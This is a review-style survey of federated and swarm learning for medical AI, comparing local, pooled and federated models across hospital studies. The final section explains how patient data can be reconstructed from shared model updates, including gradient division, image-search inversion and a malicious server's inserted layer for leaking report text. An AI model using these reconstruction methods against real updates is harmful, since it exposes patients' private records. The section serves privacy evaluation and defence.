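A German study of skin cancer compares the ways to combine hospitals' data in more detail. For *Federated Learning for Decentralized Artificial Intelligence in Melanoma Diagnostics*, Haggenmüller, Schmitt and colleagues (2024) collected 1,025 slides from 923 patients with suspicious-looking skin lesions at six university hospitals between 2021 and 2023. The task was to distinguish invasive melanoma from a harmless mole, or nevus.

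The team trained three kinds of model on slides from five of the hospitals: a federated model, with repeated merging as in a swarm; a pooled model; and an ensemble, in which each hospital trains its own model once and the five models' predictions are averaged. The team tested them on 103 other slides from the same five hospitals and 336 from the sixth.

| | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
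| *Five training hospitals* | | | |
| Federated | 0.858 | 59.5% | 94.0% |
| Pooled | 0.902 | 83.9% | 86.6% |
| Ensemble | 0.887 | 84.0% | 78.9% |
| *Sixth hospital* | | | |
| Federated | 0.913 | 80.9% | 82.5% |
| Pooled | 0.905 | 93.7% | 67.5% |
| Ensemble | 0.923 | 95.8% | 57.2% |

The pooled model had the highest AUROC at the training hospitals and the lowest at the sixth. Haggenmüller and colleagues report all these differences as highly significant (p < 0.001), but their method exaggerates the certainty. They resampled the same test patients 1,000 times, calculated the AUROCs each time and ran a significance test on the 1,000 pairs of results. With this method, running more resamples lowers the p-value even though the number of patients stays the same.

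At the training hospitals, where the test included only 37 melanomas, the confidence intervals run from 0.77 to 0.93 for the federated model and from 0.84 to 0.96 for the pooled one. Munz (2024), in *Federated Learning Models Show Potential in Melanoma-Nevus Classification, but Improvements Needed*, quotes the team's comment that the differences "may not be large in absolute terms". The study does not establish that any of the three methods ranks patients best.

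The differences in sensitivity matter more to a patient. At the sixth hospital, the federated model missed about 27 of 142 melanomas and wrongly flagged 34 of 194 moles. The ensemble missed about six melanomas but wrongly flagged 83 moles. Setting a different threshold for each model might remove much of this gap, but thresholds may not carry over between hospitals, as with CURIAL. The federated model's sensitivity was 21 percentage points higher at the sixth hospital than at the hospitals that had trained it.

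The best argument for federation comes from the study's test of pooling without one hospital, which might refuse to share its slides but still join a federation. The team retrained the pooled model five times, leaving out a different hospital each time. At the sixth hospital, these models had AUROCs of 0.830 to 0.894, all below the federated model's 0.913. The worst result came from leaving out the hospital with the most training slides. On slides from the five training hospitals, however, all five reduced models still did better than the federated one.

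Because the ensemble performed well, it is unclear whether hospitals need swarm learning. An ensemble needs no synchronisation, leader or blockchain, and each hospital sends out a finished model once instead of an update at every merge. Haggenmüller and colleagues object that running several models on each slide takes more computing power than some clinics have. This is a real drawback, but running five small networks is probably easier for a hospital than maintaining a permanent connection to its partners.

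Shi and colleagues describe the study as the first to validate federated learning for melanoma on prospective data from several hospitals. The hospitals did collect the slides prospectively, which gives a more natural mix of patients than an old archive. But the team trained and tested all the models afterwards, simulated the federation on one computer, and used the same type of scanner for every slide. It also excluded 373 slides, including other skin cancers and melanomas that had not yet become invasive. Pathologists see all of these in their daily work, and the results don't show how the models would classify them.

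### Whether the design ensures confidentiality

Swarm learning keeps patient records at each site during training, as it did with the Zurich and Cambridge scans in the breast study. But the claim that it fulfils confidentiality rules by design is much stronger than the claim that records stay on site.

The rules also cover what happens before and after training. In the breast study, the hospitals' ethics committees had to approve the use of the scans. Patients in Cambridge had given consent as part of two clinical trials, while the committees in Zurich, Aachen and Athens waived consent, partly because the scans were anonymised. ODELIA members received passwords to retrieve the anonymised test images from Athens. A server-based federation would have needed the same safeguards.

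The parameters are another problem because they come from patients' data, and someone who receives them can sometimes reconstruct part of that data. Whether they count as personal data is a legal question, whatever software the hospitals use.

Removing the server may even increase this risk. In a server-based federation, one organisation receives the individual updates, whereas in the colorectal study's swarm each site sent its parameters to the other sites. Even if only the leader received them, the leader role can move between sites, so several partners could see a hospital's updates over many merges. Secure aggregation, which reveals only the sum of the updates, could prevent this in either design.

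The developers respond that partners can add further protection. Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues write that swarm learning can "inherit" advances in differential privacy and encryption. Saldanha, Quirke and colleagues acknowledge that they did not investigate differential privacy, but argue that adding it would prevent anyone from inferring membership or reconstructing data from updates.

This plan is reasonable, but it implies that the basic design is not enough. Differential privacy also limits such attacks but does not rule them out, and the noise it adds usually reduces accuracy somewhat. None of the swarm results for cancer slides or breast scans reflects that reduction.

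### Whom the hospitals still have to trust

Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues also write that the blockchain gives "robust measures against dishonest participants". It can keep strangers out and make it hard for a member to deny having taken part. But the smart contract will still accept parameters that an authorised hospital has trained on wrong labels, by accident or on purpose. The paper describes scenarios that vary the size of the nodes, the share of patients with the disease and the laboratory methods, but none with a dishonest member.

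A dishonest leader could also send back a false average. The other hospitals could check it if they had everyone's updates, but then each would see the information that secure aggregation is meant to hide. Partners that use a server have one organisation to audit, whereas any member of a swarm might be the next leader, so each hospital has to trust all the others and the company that wrote the software.

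The argument about power is stronger. Saldanha, Quirke and colleagues worry that a central coordinator could monopolise the finished model and the profits from it. In a swarm, no single partner can withhold the merged model or stop the others from training. Hospitals that compete with each other, or that don't want a technology company in control, might reasonably value this. Yet in ordinary federated averaging, every hospital also receives the global model each round, and a contract can state who owns it. A swarm makes such a contract harder to break, but the partners still have to agree in writing on who may join, who may sell the model and who pays for repairs.

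Connecting the hospitals directly also creates practical difficulties. In the fully meshed network that Tajabadi and colleagues describe, every site connects to every other. The nine sites listed in the ODELIA set-up instructions would need 36 connections in such a network, compared with nine to a central server. The instructions also include a check for open network ports, which hospital IT departments are often reluctant to allow.

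A server can make this easier. Babendererde, Lemke and colleagues (2026), in *Nationwide federated learning for histopathology*, trained models at university hospitals in Cologne, Essen and Leipzig without opening any ports in the hospitals' firewalls. All messages went through a relay computer outside the firewalls to a server in Darmstadt. The team used only public slides, so the study tested the connections and not the handling of patients' data. The relay let the three hospitals work together, but it added another central machine, the kind of component swarm learning was designed to remove.

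## Risk prediction from patient records: which hospitals gain from joining

A hospital with years of structured records, such as vital signs, blood results and diagnosis codes, can often train a usable risk model on its own. Before it takes on the contracts and security reviews of a federation, it needs to know how much better the shared model would be for its own patients, and whether it could get a similar model without joining.

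### Twenty-one Brazilian hospitals and three kinds of model

Wichmann and colleagues calculated the gain separately for each of 21 hospitals across Brazil. Their data cover 17,022 patients who had a COVID-19 test between March and August 2020. The models predict death in hospital from age, sex and 20 routine measurements, such as breathing rate and platelet count, taken within a day of the test. The team compared the local and federated models on the fifth of patients that each hospital held back.

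Federation raised AUROC by an average of 0.0018 for logistic regression, 0.0599 for a neural network and 0.0528 for a random forest, a method in which many decision trees vote. Hospitals with fewer than 500 patients gained most. At the smallest hospital, which had 86 patients, AUROC rose by 0.351 for the neural network and 0.368 for the random forest. At the two largest hospitals, logistic regression and the neural network performed slightly better when trained locally than when federated.

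Hospital size and model type matter for the same reason. The logistic regression has 23 adjustable numbers, and the neural network has nearly 700. The smallest hospital had about 69 patients to train on, only some of whom died. Even 23 numbers are hard to estimate from so few patients, though a penalty on large coefficients keeps the estimates from becoming extreme. A network with 700 will mostly fit chance patterns in those 69 patients' data, so adding patients from other hospitals can help it far more.

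The random forest combines trees by vote instead of averaging models. The server assigns each hospital a share of the 550 trees in proportion to its number of patients and collects the finished trees once. Trees from an unusual hospital can be outvoted, but they do not alter the trees from other hospitals. Sixteen of the 21 hospitals gained from the forest on average. The averaged neural network was more erratic, and at a hospital in Luziânia it lowered AUROC by 0.088 (95% CI 0.027 to 0.153).

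Under that rule, the hospital with 86 patients would grow about three of the 550 trees. Its large gain therefore came almost entirely from other hospitals' trees, and it would have had nearly the same forest if it had contributed nothing.

The individual results are uncertain. The smallest hospital had about 17 test patients, and the interval for its forest's gain runs from 0.091 to 0.631. At most hospitals, the interval includes zero. Each figure also compares a federated method with the local version of the same method, and the team did little tuning. A weak baseline makes federation look better, as with CURIAL's local networks. A small hospital with a poor local neural network might do well enough with a local logistic regression.

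How much a hospital gains from joining may depend more on its number of deaths than its number of patients, since even a large hospital can have too few deaths to learn from. In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026), federation raised AUROC by an average of 0.017, and hospitals with low mortality gained the most. Hospitals with larger test sets also tended to gain more.

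### Surgical complications in Florida

Wichmann's team had no pooled model, but *Federated Learning with Multi-Partner OneFlorida+ Consortium Data for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications* (Ren, Vemuri and colleagues, 2026) compared local, federated and pooled models on the same patients. The team began with the records of 1,455,294 hospital patients from OneFlorida+, a research network of 14 health systems. After it excluded patients without major surgery and some others, 358,644 patients and 494,163 operations remained, from five partners. The team simulated the federation, using data from three partners for training and from the other two for external validation.

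The model is a neural network that uses 99 items known before the operation to predict four outcomes. The best training method was SCAFFOLD, a variant of federated averaging that corrects for the way each site's own data pull its training steps away from the group's. The partners' data differed considerably. In the training data, 15% of operations at Partner 3 led to intensive care, compared with 2% at Partner 4.

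The table gives AUROCs for each partner's most recent 30% of operations, in the order local, federated, pooled.

| | Partner 3 | Partner 4 | Partner 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0.87 / 0.85 / 0.87 | 0.95 / 0.94 / 0.94 | 0.80 / 0.79 / 0.76 |
| Ventilation | 0.89 / 0.90 / 0.89 | 0.96 / 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.80 / 0.81 / 0.78 |
| Kidney injury | 0.81 / 0.82 / 0.78 | 0.95 / 0.95 / 0.89 | 0.79 / 0.80 / 0.76 |
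| Death in hospital | 0.91 / 0.89 / 0.88 | 0.95 / 0.96 / 0.89 | 0.87 / 0.88 / 0.83 |

The federated model beat the partner's own model by 0.01 in six of the 12 comparisons, tied in two, and lost by 0.01 or 0.02 in four. These partners each had between 60,000 and 141,000 operations to train on, and by this measure they had almost nothing to gain from joining.

The pooled model never beat a partner's local model, though one would expect it to be the best because it trained on the same operations as the federated model without the complications of averaging. Ren and colleagues treat the federated model's advantage over it as evidence for federation, but it seems at least as likely that the pooled model was poorly trained. The federated version also let each partner remove outliers and fill in missing values separately, which may have suited such different hospitals better.

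Local models did badly at other partners. Partner 4's model for intensive care had an AUROC of 0.95 at Partner 4 but 0.64 at Partner 3. At the two outside partners, however, Partner 3's local model did about as well as the federated model on three outcomes and better on kidney injury (0.78 against 0.73), the only outcome with more than 41 cases at those partners. The federated model's AUROC of 0.97 for death at the outside partners is based on 11 deaths.

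Even a reliable AUROC can be a poor guide to a model's usefulness when the outcome is this rare. At Partner 4, 62 of 66,499 test operations ended in death. At the published sensitivity of 94% and specificity of 85%, the federated model would flag about 58 of those deaths, along with nearly 10,000 operations that the patient survived.

In a further test, the team fine-tuned the federated model at each partner and added the surgeon's identity as an input. The AUROC for intensive care at Partner 3 rose from 0.85 to 0.87, which only matched the local model. Other AUROCs rose by 0.01 at most. The local models did not use the surgeon's identity, so a fair comparison would have added it to them too.

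### Intensive-care records from three health systems

Larger models might need more data than any one hospital has. Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, tested this with a 76.9-million-parameter model and 122,251 intensive-care stays from the University of Chicago, Northwestern Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston.

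The network, much like a language model, reads a hospital stay as a sequence of events, such as a drug dose, a transfer or a potassium result in the lowest tenth, and learns to predict the next one. It then condenses each patient's first 24 hours into a list of numbers, which a logistic regression uses to predict 12 later outcomes, including death, ventilation and low blood pressure. Experts had already converted all three systems' records to a common format. The team had the records in one place, so it could train a pooled model and simulate the federation.

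| Mean AUROC over 12 tasks | Chicago | Northwestern | Beth Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | 22,000 | 65,756 | 34,495 |
| Local, one pass through the data | 0.770 | 0.794 | 0.798 |
| Federated averaging, one pass | 0.770 | 0.790 | 0.784 |
| Pooled, one pass | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.808 |
| Local, five passes | 0.801 | 0.809 | 0.821 |
| Pooled, five passes | 0.805 | 0.818 | 0.824 |
| Local LightGBM | 0.787 | 0.793 | 0.800 |

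When models trained for one pass through the data, pooling the records raised AUROC by 0.008 to 0.020, and federated training lost all of that gain. Training longer on local records, with added safeguards against overfitting, helped each health system more than pooling did. LightGBM, a standard method based on decision trees, also beat the federated network at all three health systems using local data alone. Training the federated model for five passes might have narrowed the gap, but Burkhart and colleagues did not do this.

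They conclude that federated training itself is not the main problem. Even with the records in one place, data from patients in Boston did little to help predict outcomes for patients in Chicago. A common format gives a potassium result the same name everywhere, but hospitals may still differ in how often they measure potassium and how they respond to the result.

When the team restricted a health system to a small sample of its own stays, however, a federated model from the other two systems generally beat its local network. The local network caught up at around 3,000 training examples, with some variation by site and measure. A new intensive-care unit could therefore start with a shared model and switch to a local one later. It would still need outcome data from some of its own patients, because the final logistic regression appears to be fitted to the receiving system's training patients.

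That detail also affects the claim that these networks transfer well between health systems. When the models were moved from one system to another, AUROC fell by 0.025 for the five-pass network and by 0.079 for LightGBM. If the network's last step could adjust to local patients and LightGBM could not, part of the difference comes from that adjustment.

The number of averaging rounds mattered little after the first few. Mean AUROC was 0.767 when the sites averaged their models once, 0.779 after five rounds, and 0.781 after either 10 or 50. The method of combining updates mattered much more. FedAdam, a server-side method that adapts the size of each step, cut AUROC at Chicago to about 0.63.

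### Iron deficiency in hospital patients and blood donors

In the Florida and intensive-care studies, the federation ran on data the researchers already held. Zhang, Deltadahl and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding-Based Federated Learning with Runtime Governance for Iron Deficiency Prediction*, trained a model across two working institutions, Amsterdam University Medical Centre and NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs blood donation in England. They call this a deployment, and training did take place inside both institutions, but no clinician used the predictions.

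The model uses a routine blood count to estimate whether a person's level of ferritin, a protein that reflects iron stores, is below 15 micrograms per litre. The two institutions measure ferritin for different reasons. In Amsterdam, doctors order the test because they suspect a deficiency, want to rule out iron overload or are following treatment. The British data come from INTERVAL, a trial of how often people can safely give blood, which tested everyone and excluded donors with established anaemia. Its iron-deficient donors therefore tend to have mild, early deficiency, which is harder to detect because it changes the blood count less.

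| Training data | Amsterdam | Blood donors |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 44,032 | about 31,000 |
| Ferritin below 15 | 2.8% | 19.5% |
| Median ferritin in the rest | 602 | 39 |

The label also means something slightly different in each place. Inflammation, which is common among hospital patients, raises ferritin regardless of iron stores. Some people in Amsterdam who lack iron will therefore have ferritin above 15 and be labelled healthy in the training data. Zhang and colleagues note that clinicians often use a cut-off of 30 to allow for this.

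An existing network, DeepCBC, turned each blood count into 256 numbers at the site where the sample was taken. The institutions together trained only a small classifier on these numbers, with 41,601 parameters, so they exchanged about a thousandth of the data they would have sent if they had trained DeepCBC too.

Ordinary federated averaging weights each site by its number of samples, so Amsterdam got about 59% of the weight. But Amsterdam had only about 1,200 iron-deficient samples, the cases the model was supposed to find, compared with roughly 6,000 from the donors.

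### How personalised aggregation works

Personalised aggregation lets each site keep a model suited to its own patients while learning from the other sites. FedMAP, the method used here, repeats three steps.

1. Each site trains its classifier to fit its own data, with a penalty R for moving away from the shared model. FedProx sets its penalty by a fixed formula, but in FedMAP a small neural network learns part of it, so some departures can cost more than others.
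2. Each site returns its parameters with a weight.
3. The server averages the parameters using those weights, then adjusts the penalty.

The weight for site k is

ω_k ∝ P(D_k | θ_k) exp(−R(θ_k))

where θ_k is the site's parameters and P(D_k | θ_k) measures how well they fit its data, D_k. A site gets more influence if its model fits well and stays close to the shared one. Suppose two sites fit their data equally well but have penalties of 0.5 and 1.5. Their weights are in the ratio e^−0.5 to e^−1.5, or about 73% to 27%, however many patients each has. In practice, the fit term needs some rescaling, since the probability of a whole dataset shrinks with every patient added, and this short form of the equation omits that step.

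| | Amsterdam AUROC | Donor AUROC | Amsterdam balanced accuracy | Donor balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 0.947 | 0.856 | 0.896 | 0.734 |
| Federated averaging | 0.938 | 0.843 | 0.844 | 0.772 |
| FedProx | 0.945 | 0.849 | 0.854 | 0.777 |
| FedMAP | 0.959 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.788 |

Federated averaging made the ranking worse at both institutions, so both would have done better training alone. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the extra weight given to Amsterdam, but that cannot easily explain why Amsterdam's ranking got worse too. Their other evidence suggests a simpler reason, which is that a single compromise classifier may suit neither group. Of the 256 numbers from DeepCBC, the five that best separated iron-deficient samples from others in Amsterdam were all different from the five best among the donors.

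FedMAP raised AUROC by about 0.01 at each site, but the published intervals make this gain look more certain than it is. Amsterdam's test set has about 1,600 iron-deficient samples, so sampling variation alone should give an interval of roughly ±0.007, close to the one published for the local model. The interval for FedMAP is ±0.0004, so it must measure something other than sampling variation. The gain could still be real, because both models scored the same samples, but the team did not run a paired test. It also did not compare FedMAP with the obvious simpler alternative, federated averaging followed by a little fine-tuning at each site.

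Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, depends on the decision threshold. Among donors, it rose with all three federated methods, even the two that ranked donors less well, so much of the improvement must come from the threshold's position. In Amsterdam, balanced accuracy fell with all three methods. The team did not check calibration, which matters here because prevalence differed sevenfold between the sites, so one site's predicted risks could easily be misleading at the other.

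### Permissions and logs while training runs

Hospitals normally set out what a partner may do in a written agreement, but an agreement cannot stop a computer from sending something it should not. The iron deficiency study ran on FLA³, a platform that checks each action as it happens. *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026) describes the platform and argues that most existing software lacks enforceable controls over who takes part, what they may do and how others can check it later.

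Each study on FLA³ is a separate federation with its own members and roles. When a site's computer or the coordinator requests an action, a policy engine checks for a rule that allows it and blocks the action if there is none. For example, a site may send parameters only during its assigned time window. The engine blocks any transfer attempted at another time before anything leaves the network, and the log records the time and the rule that applied.

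Members can add entries to the log but cannot alter old ones, and each entry is digitally signed. An institution can later reconstruct who requested a training run, when, and under which policy. Zhang and colleagues write that neither institution could have taken part without such controls, because one must follow Dutch rules and the other British ones.

These controls handle the administrative tasks for which swarm learning uses a blockchain, but they still rely on a central coordinator. Like a blockchain, they cannot detect wrong labels or limit what an update reveals about patients. The team did not test privacy attacks.

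### Contributing, or only using the finished model

Most studies compare joining a federation with training alone, but a hospital can also let others train the model and then use it. Kazlouski, Montoya Perez and colleagues (2025) call this free-riding, without meaning it as a criticism, in *Towards practical federated learning and evaluation for medical prediction models*. They devised a test at the University of Turku to measure what a hospital loses by it.

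The leave-silo-out test removes one hospital (a "silo") from training, trains the federated model on the rest, and tests it on the missing hospital's patients. A companion test puts a chosen number of that hospital's patients back into training and keeps others for testing. The difference between the two results is what the hospital gains by contributing. The full benefit of joining then has two parts:

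joining − local = (free-riding − local) + (joining − free-riding)

The team simulated a federation using public prostate cancer datasets from 11 sites, with between 133 and about 1,640 patients each. The model is a logistic regression with eight coefficients that estimates whether a man has significant cancer and so needs a biopsy. Averaged over the sites, AUROC was 0.847 for the pooled model, 0.842 for the federated one, 0.840 for local models and 0.839 for free-riding. In the equation, the federated model's gain of 0.002 over local models is the sum of −0.001 (free-riding minus local) and 0.003 (federated minus free-riding).

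Results differed by hospital size, which the averages don't show. Small hospitals did better with the other hospitals' model than with their own, but adding their patients to the training barely improved it. From about 250 patients, contributing began to help noticeably, but by then the hospital's own model was better still. Kazlouski and colleagues conclude that, for this task, a hospital should use the others' model without contributing until it has about 250 cases and then train alone, so joining is not the best choice at any size.

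If every hospital followed that advice, there would be no shared model to use. The team suggests that a fixed group of large hospitals could maintain one and share it with small hospitals, for free or for a fee. The large hospitals would need some other reason to do so, such as payment or a model that also works at their partners. The multi-hospital models did work better at other hospitals, scoring 4.1 percentage points higher on average than single-hospital models when the team tested each model on the other hospitals' patients. As with EXAM's 38%, the comparison favours the shared models because those other hospitals had helped to train them.

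The 250-patient threshold comes from a model with eight coefficients. In the intensive-care study, which used a much larger network, local models matched the jointly trained ones at about 3,000 examples. In the Brazilian study, the gains from joining faded somewhere above 500. A hospital planning to train on images or free text should expect a higher threshold, and one predicting a rare event should count events rather than patients.

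Hospitals that stay out can also lose accuracy. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness* (2026) reports a similar test using aggregation methods that resist bad updates. Leaving a hospital out of training lowered accuracy on its own patients by up to 34.4 percentage points for heart disease, at a Hungarian site, and by up to 42 points for skin images. These are the worst cases across many combinations of site and method. They compare joining with free-riding (using the shared model without helping to train it), so a local model might have recovered some of the loss. They show that a model trained elsewhere can fail badly at a hospital whose patients differ from the rest. Where one site held more than half the data and the method took a weighted median, the others lost at most 0.7 points by leaving, because that site determined the result whether or not they joined.

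The choice also depends on data quality. One American site in the Turku study had a poor local model, and the federated model made better predictions for the site's patients when it was trained without the site's data. However, *Federated Deep Learning for Privacy-Preserving Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction* (2026) found that a large cohort with less precisely recorded outcomes may still help when combined with a smaller one that has accurate, digitally linked outcomes.

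### What 8,149 comparisons add up to

In *Comparing decentralized machine learning and AI clinical models to local and centralized alternatives*, Diniz, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) collected every comparison they could find in 160 articles published up to March 2024 and counted how often each approach performed better. Most of the 710 models in their "decentralised" group are federated, but the group also includes swarm learning and ensembles.

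| Measure | Decentralised beats local | Pooled beats decentralised |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 82% | 51% |
| Specificity | 76% | 54% |
| Accuracy | 83% | 78% |
| Dice score | 72% | 78% |

Decentralised models ranked patients about as well as pooled models did, but their accuracy, which depends on a threshold, was usually lower. Diniz and colleagues attribute this difference to calibration problems. That fits the results from CURIAL, whose rankings carried over between hospitals better than its thresholds did.

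The 82% against local models seems inconsistent with the results from Florida, Chicago and Turku, where local models did about as well. But it is only a count of wins, so a gain of 0.001 counts as much as a gain of 0.3, and a hospital with 86 patients counts as much as one with 60,000. Many of the local models may also have been weak. The comparisons are far from independent, since the original swarm learning paper alone supplies 1,309 of them, or 16%. Removing the articles with the most comparisons generally changed the shares by less than ten percentage points, which addresses the lack of independence but not the other problems. The reviewers did not assess publication bias, and a team whose federation fails to beat local training has less reason to publish.

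The review also examines how often a change of method moves a result past 0.80, which it treats as the threshold for clinical viability. When pooled and decentralised models both passed, the pooled model's typical advantage was only 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points. When a decentralised model passed and the local one did not, the typical gain was 7.6 points for AUROC and 27 for sensitivity. These gains are large partly because the calculation includes only cases where the change of method moved the result past the threshold. The threshold has little clinical meaning. A sensitivity of 0.80 could be acceptable for predicting a long hospital stay but dangerous for ruling out cancer. The Florida model for predicting death easily passed 0.80, yet nearly all its alarms were false.

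### Cardiovascular models and untested hospitals

A second review, *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), covers how 22 studies from 2022 to 2025 tested their models.

| Feature | Studies out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Data from real, separate sites | 9 |
| Test at a held-out site or in an external group | 6 |
| Test on a later period | 1 |
| Calibration fully reported | 2 |
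| Analysis of patient subgroups | 0 |
| Complete plan for monitoring and updates | 0 |

The reviewers judged 18 of the 22 to be at high risk of bias, mostly because of how the teams analysed their results. Some of the highest scores come from the least demanding tests. Alasmari and colleagues reported 99% accuracy using public datasets and simulated sites, whereas Yordanov and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.67 using data from real patients at 16 Dutch hospitals.

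The better-designed studies disagree about the benefit of joining, and their differences fit the pattern by size. Goto and colleagues trained a model to detect hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an uncommon thickening of the heart muscle, from heart tracings and ultrasound. In external validation, the federated model's AUROC was 0.90 to 0.96, compared with 0.79 to 0.82 for models from single sites. Heo and colleagues predicted which emergency patients at two large Korean hospitals would need critical treatment, a much more common event, and tested on data from a later period. The local model did better in that study, at 0.910 compared with 0.896 for the federated model.

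The Dutch study shows why calibration needs to be checked separately from ranking. Its models predicted death within 30 days of a heart valve replacement through a catheter. The federated model ranked patients almost as well as the pooled one (0.67 against 0.68), but its calibration, the accuracy of its predicted risks, varied between hospitals. Li and colleagues consider the variation large enough to affect clinical decisions.

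A model can be badly miscalibrated even when it ranks patients well by risk. In the blockchain study of hospital deaths, the models had AUROCs close to 0.9. Their Brier scores, which measure the average squared error of a predicted probability (lower is better), were between 0.099 and 0.136. Giving every patient the same risk, equal to the overall death rate of about 2%, would have scored 0.021. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* warns that clinical use would require recalibration. A hospital can check the recalibrated model only against outcomes among its own patients.

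## Reconstructing patient data from shared model updates

Attackers have two main ways to extract patient information from model updates or a finished model. In gradient inversion, the attacker reconstructs training examples, such as a scan or a line from a report. In membership inference, the attacker already has a person's record and tries to work out whether the hospital trained on it.

Most experiments assume an "honest but curious" server, which runs the training correctly while somebody with access to it studies the updates.

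### Dividing one gradient by another

The simplest case is one patient and one layer of a network. The layer multiplies the patient's measurements x by weights W and adds biases b, so its i-th output is

z_i = W_i · x + b_i

where W_i is the i-th row of weights. Let L be the model's error on this patient, and let g_i be the rate at which L changes with z_i. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂W_i = g_i x and ∂L/∂b_i = g_i

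The update contains both gradients. Dividing the first by the second returns x, as long as g_i is not zero.

Suppose a patient is 70 years old, with an oxygen saturation of 91% and a breathing rate of 24, and g_i is −0.2. The weight gradients are −14, −18.2 and −4.8, and the bias gradient is −0.2. Dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient gives 70, 91 and 24. If the hospital instead takes one training step and sends its changed parameters, the step size multiplies all four numbers and cancels out in the division.

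If the update also includes a 40-year-old with a saturation of 98% and a breathing rate of 16, for whom g_i is −0.3, the two patients' gradients add up. The division then gives an age of 52, a saturation of 95.2% and a breathing rate of 19.2, which are weighted averages that match neither patient.

However, mixing patients does not always protect them. Many networks use units that switch off when z_i is negative, which makes g_i zero. If a unit is on for only one patient in the batch, the division returns that patient's measurements exactly.

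### Searching for an image

Image networks usually begin with layers that do not allow this division, so the attacker searches for the image instead.

1. Start with a guess, such as random noise or an average chest X-ray.
2. Run the current global model on the guess and calculate the gradient it would produce.
3. Compare that gradient with the one the hospital sent.
4. Adjust the pixels slightly to reduce the difference, and repeat thousands of times.

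In symbols, the attacker looks for the image x that minimises

d(∇L(x, y), g*) + λR(x)

where g* is the hospital's gradient, y is the image's label, d measures the difference between gradients, and R penalises speckled images, with λ setting the strength of the penalty.

A larger batch makes the search harder because the attacker must recover more images from an update of the same size. Several local training steps also make it harder because each step uses different images and slightly different parameters, but the attacker sees only the total change.

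The third obstacle is batch normalisation, in which a network rescales its internal values using the mean and variance of the current batch. An attacker who doesn't know these statistics calculates the wrong gradient even for the right image. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) showed that some leading attacks assumed the attacker knew both the statistics and the labels, and were much weaker without this knowledge. The paper still classes batches smaller than 32 as unsafe.

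A hospital's update may reveal its batch statistics. Under common settings, each training step sets a network's running mean to 90% of its old value plus 10% of the batch mean. The server sent out the old value and receives the new one, so it can calculate the batch mean as 10 × new − 9 × old. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, used this calculation to strengthen their attack. The calculation is exact only when the hospital takes a single training step before sending its update.

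### What attackers recovered from scans

*Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known medical test. The researchers all worked at NVIDIA, which supplies federated learning software. They simulated a federation that detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Eight sites had between 8 and 512 training images each and used batches of four or eight. A ninth had one training image and used a batch size of one.

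The attacker knew the current global model, each site's update, the training settings and the normalisation statistics, and started the reconstruction from an average of other people's chest X-rays. The attack recovered a recognisable image only from the ninth site, and it failed there too if the attacker lacked the current global model or ignored the changing normalisation statistics. For the other sites, reconstructions from late in training looked like real chest X-rays but matched none of the training images. Results for retinal photographs were similar.

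Hatamizadeh and colleagues conclude that earlier work probably exaggerated the danger. Their test favoured the attacker, since most hospitals would train on far more than eight images per round, but it covered only one type of network. A few reconstructions from the other sites had similarity scores high enough to suggest a leak, but the team dismissed these after looking at the images.

In *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026) attacked a model that turns brain MRI scans into synthetic CT scans for planning radiotherapy. Four centres trained the model in a simulated federation. The attacker had the gradient from a single slice, whereas normal training used batches of eight. The attack recovered coarse shapes but no identifiable detail, with a structural similarity of 0.16, where 1 means identical.

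Raggio and colleagues describe this as an upper bound on the risk, which is too strong. They tested a network with batch normalisation using a 2019 attack that does not match normalisation statistics. In the chest X-ray study, an attack that did not account for the changing statistics failed on an image that a better attack recovered.

Valadi and colleagues, most of whom work at the Swedish federated learning company Scaleout Systems, tested newer networks on ordinary photographs. They gave the attacker an update computed from a single image, along with the correct label. Only one of five modern networks yielded a partly recognisable picture. However, moving the normalisation in ResNet-18, an older network, from after each convolution to before it made images recoverable. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a reassuring result for one network applies to another, even one with a similar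 design.

Their tests exclude attackers who have a generative model trained on similar images, though they acknowledge that such attacks can be considerably stronger. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) explains how these attacks work. The attacker adjusts the numbers that control the generator, which are far fewer than the pixels in the image, so the search covers only realistic images. The generator also adds made-up anatomy, so a convincing X-ray may not show a real patient.

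A faithful reconstruction of a patient's chest X-ray would be a serious privacy breach even without a name on it. *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature of medical chest X-ray data* reports results suggesting that an X-ray can identify someone much as a fingerprint does, though an attacker would need another X-ray of the same person for comparison.

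Concern about reconstruction has already affected at least one project. Valadi and colleagues report that a Swedish pilot, in which two healthcare providers predicted readmission after heart failure, ended without an extension. The country's privacy authority had concluded that the model's weights might expose sensitive information. The model used tabular records, so tests on images provide little evidence about its risk.

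### Medical reports and a server that changes the model

A dishonest server can do much more. In *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports*, Parampottupadam, Martínez Mora and colleagues (2026) simulated six hospitals training a small language model on radiology reports and discharge summaries. Before sending out the model, the server added a layer so that division would work on a whole batch.

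The layer has 1,000 units with stepped thresholds, so each unit responds to slightly fewer inputs than the one before. Subtracting the gradients of neighbouring units leaves only the contribution of inputs that fall between their two thresholds. If only one input does, dividing the difference in weight gradients by the difference in bias gradients recovers it exactly. Each input is the numerical code for a token (a word or part of a word), so the server can look up the text.

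With batches of 64 discharge-summary passages, each 32 tokens long, the attack recovered 65% to 70% of the passages exactly. With batches of 256, it recovered 27% to 29%, because in larger batches more tokens fall between the same thresholds and get mixed together. But some rounds at the largest batch size still leaked about as much as rounds at the smallest.

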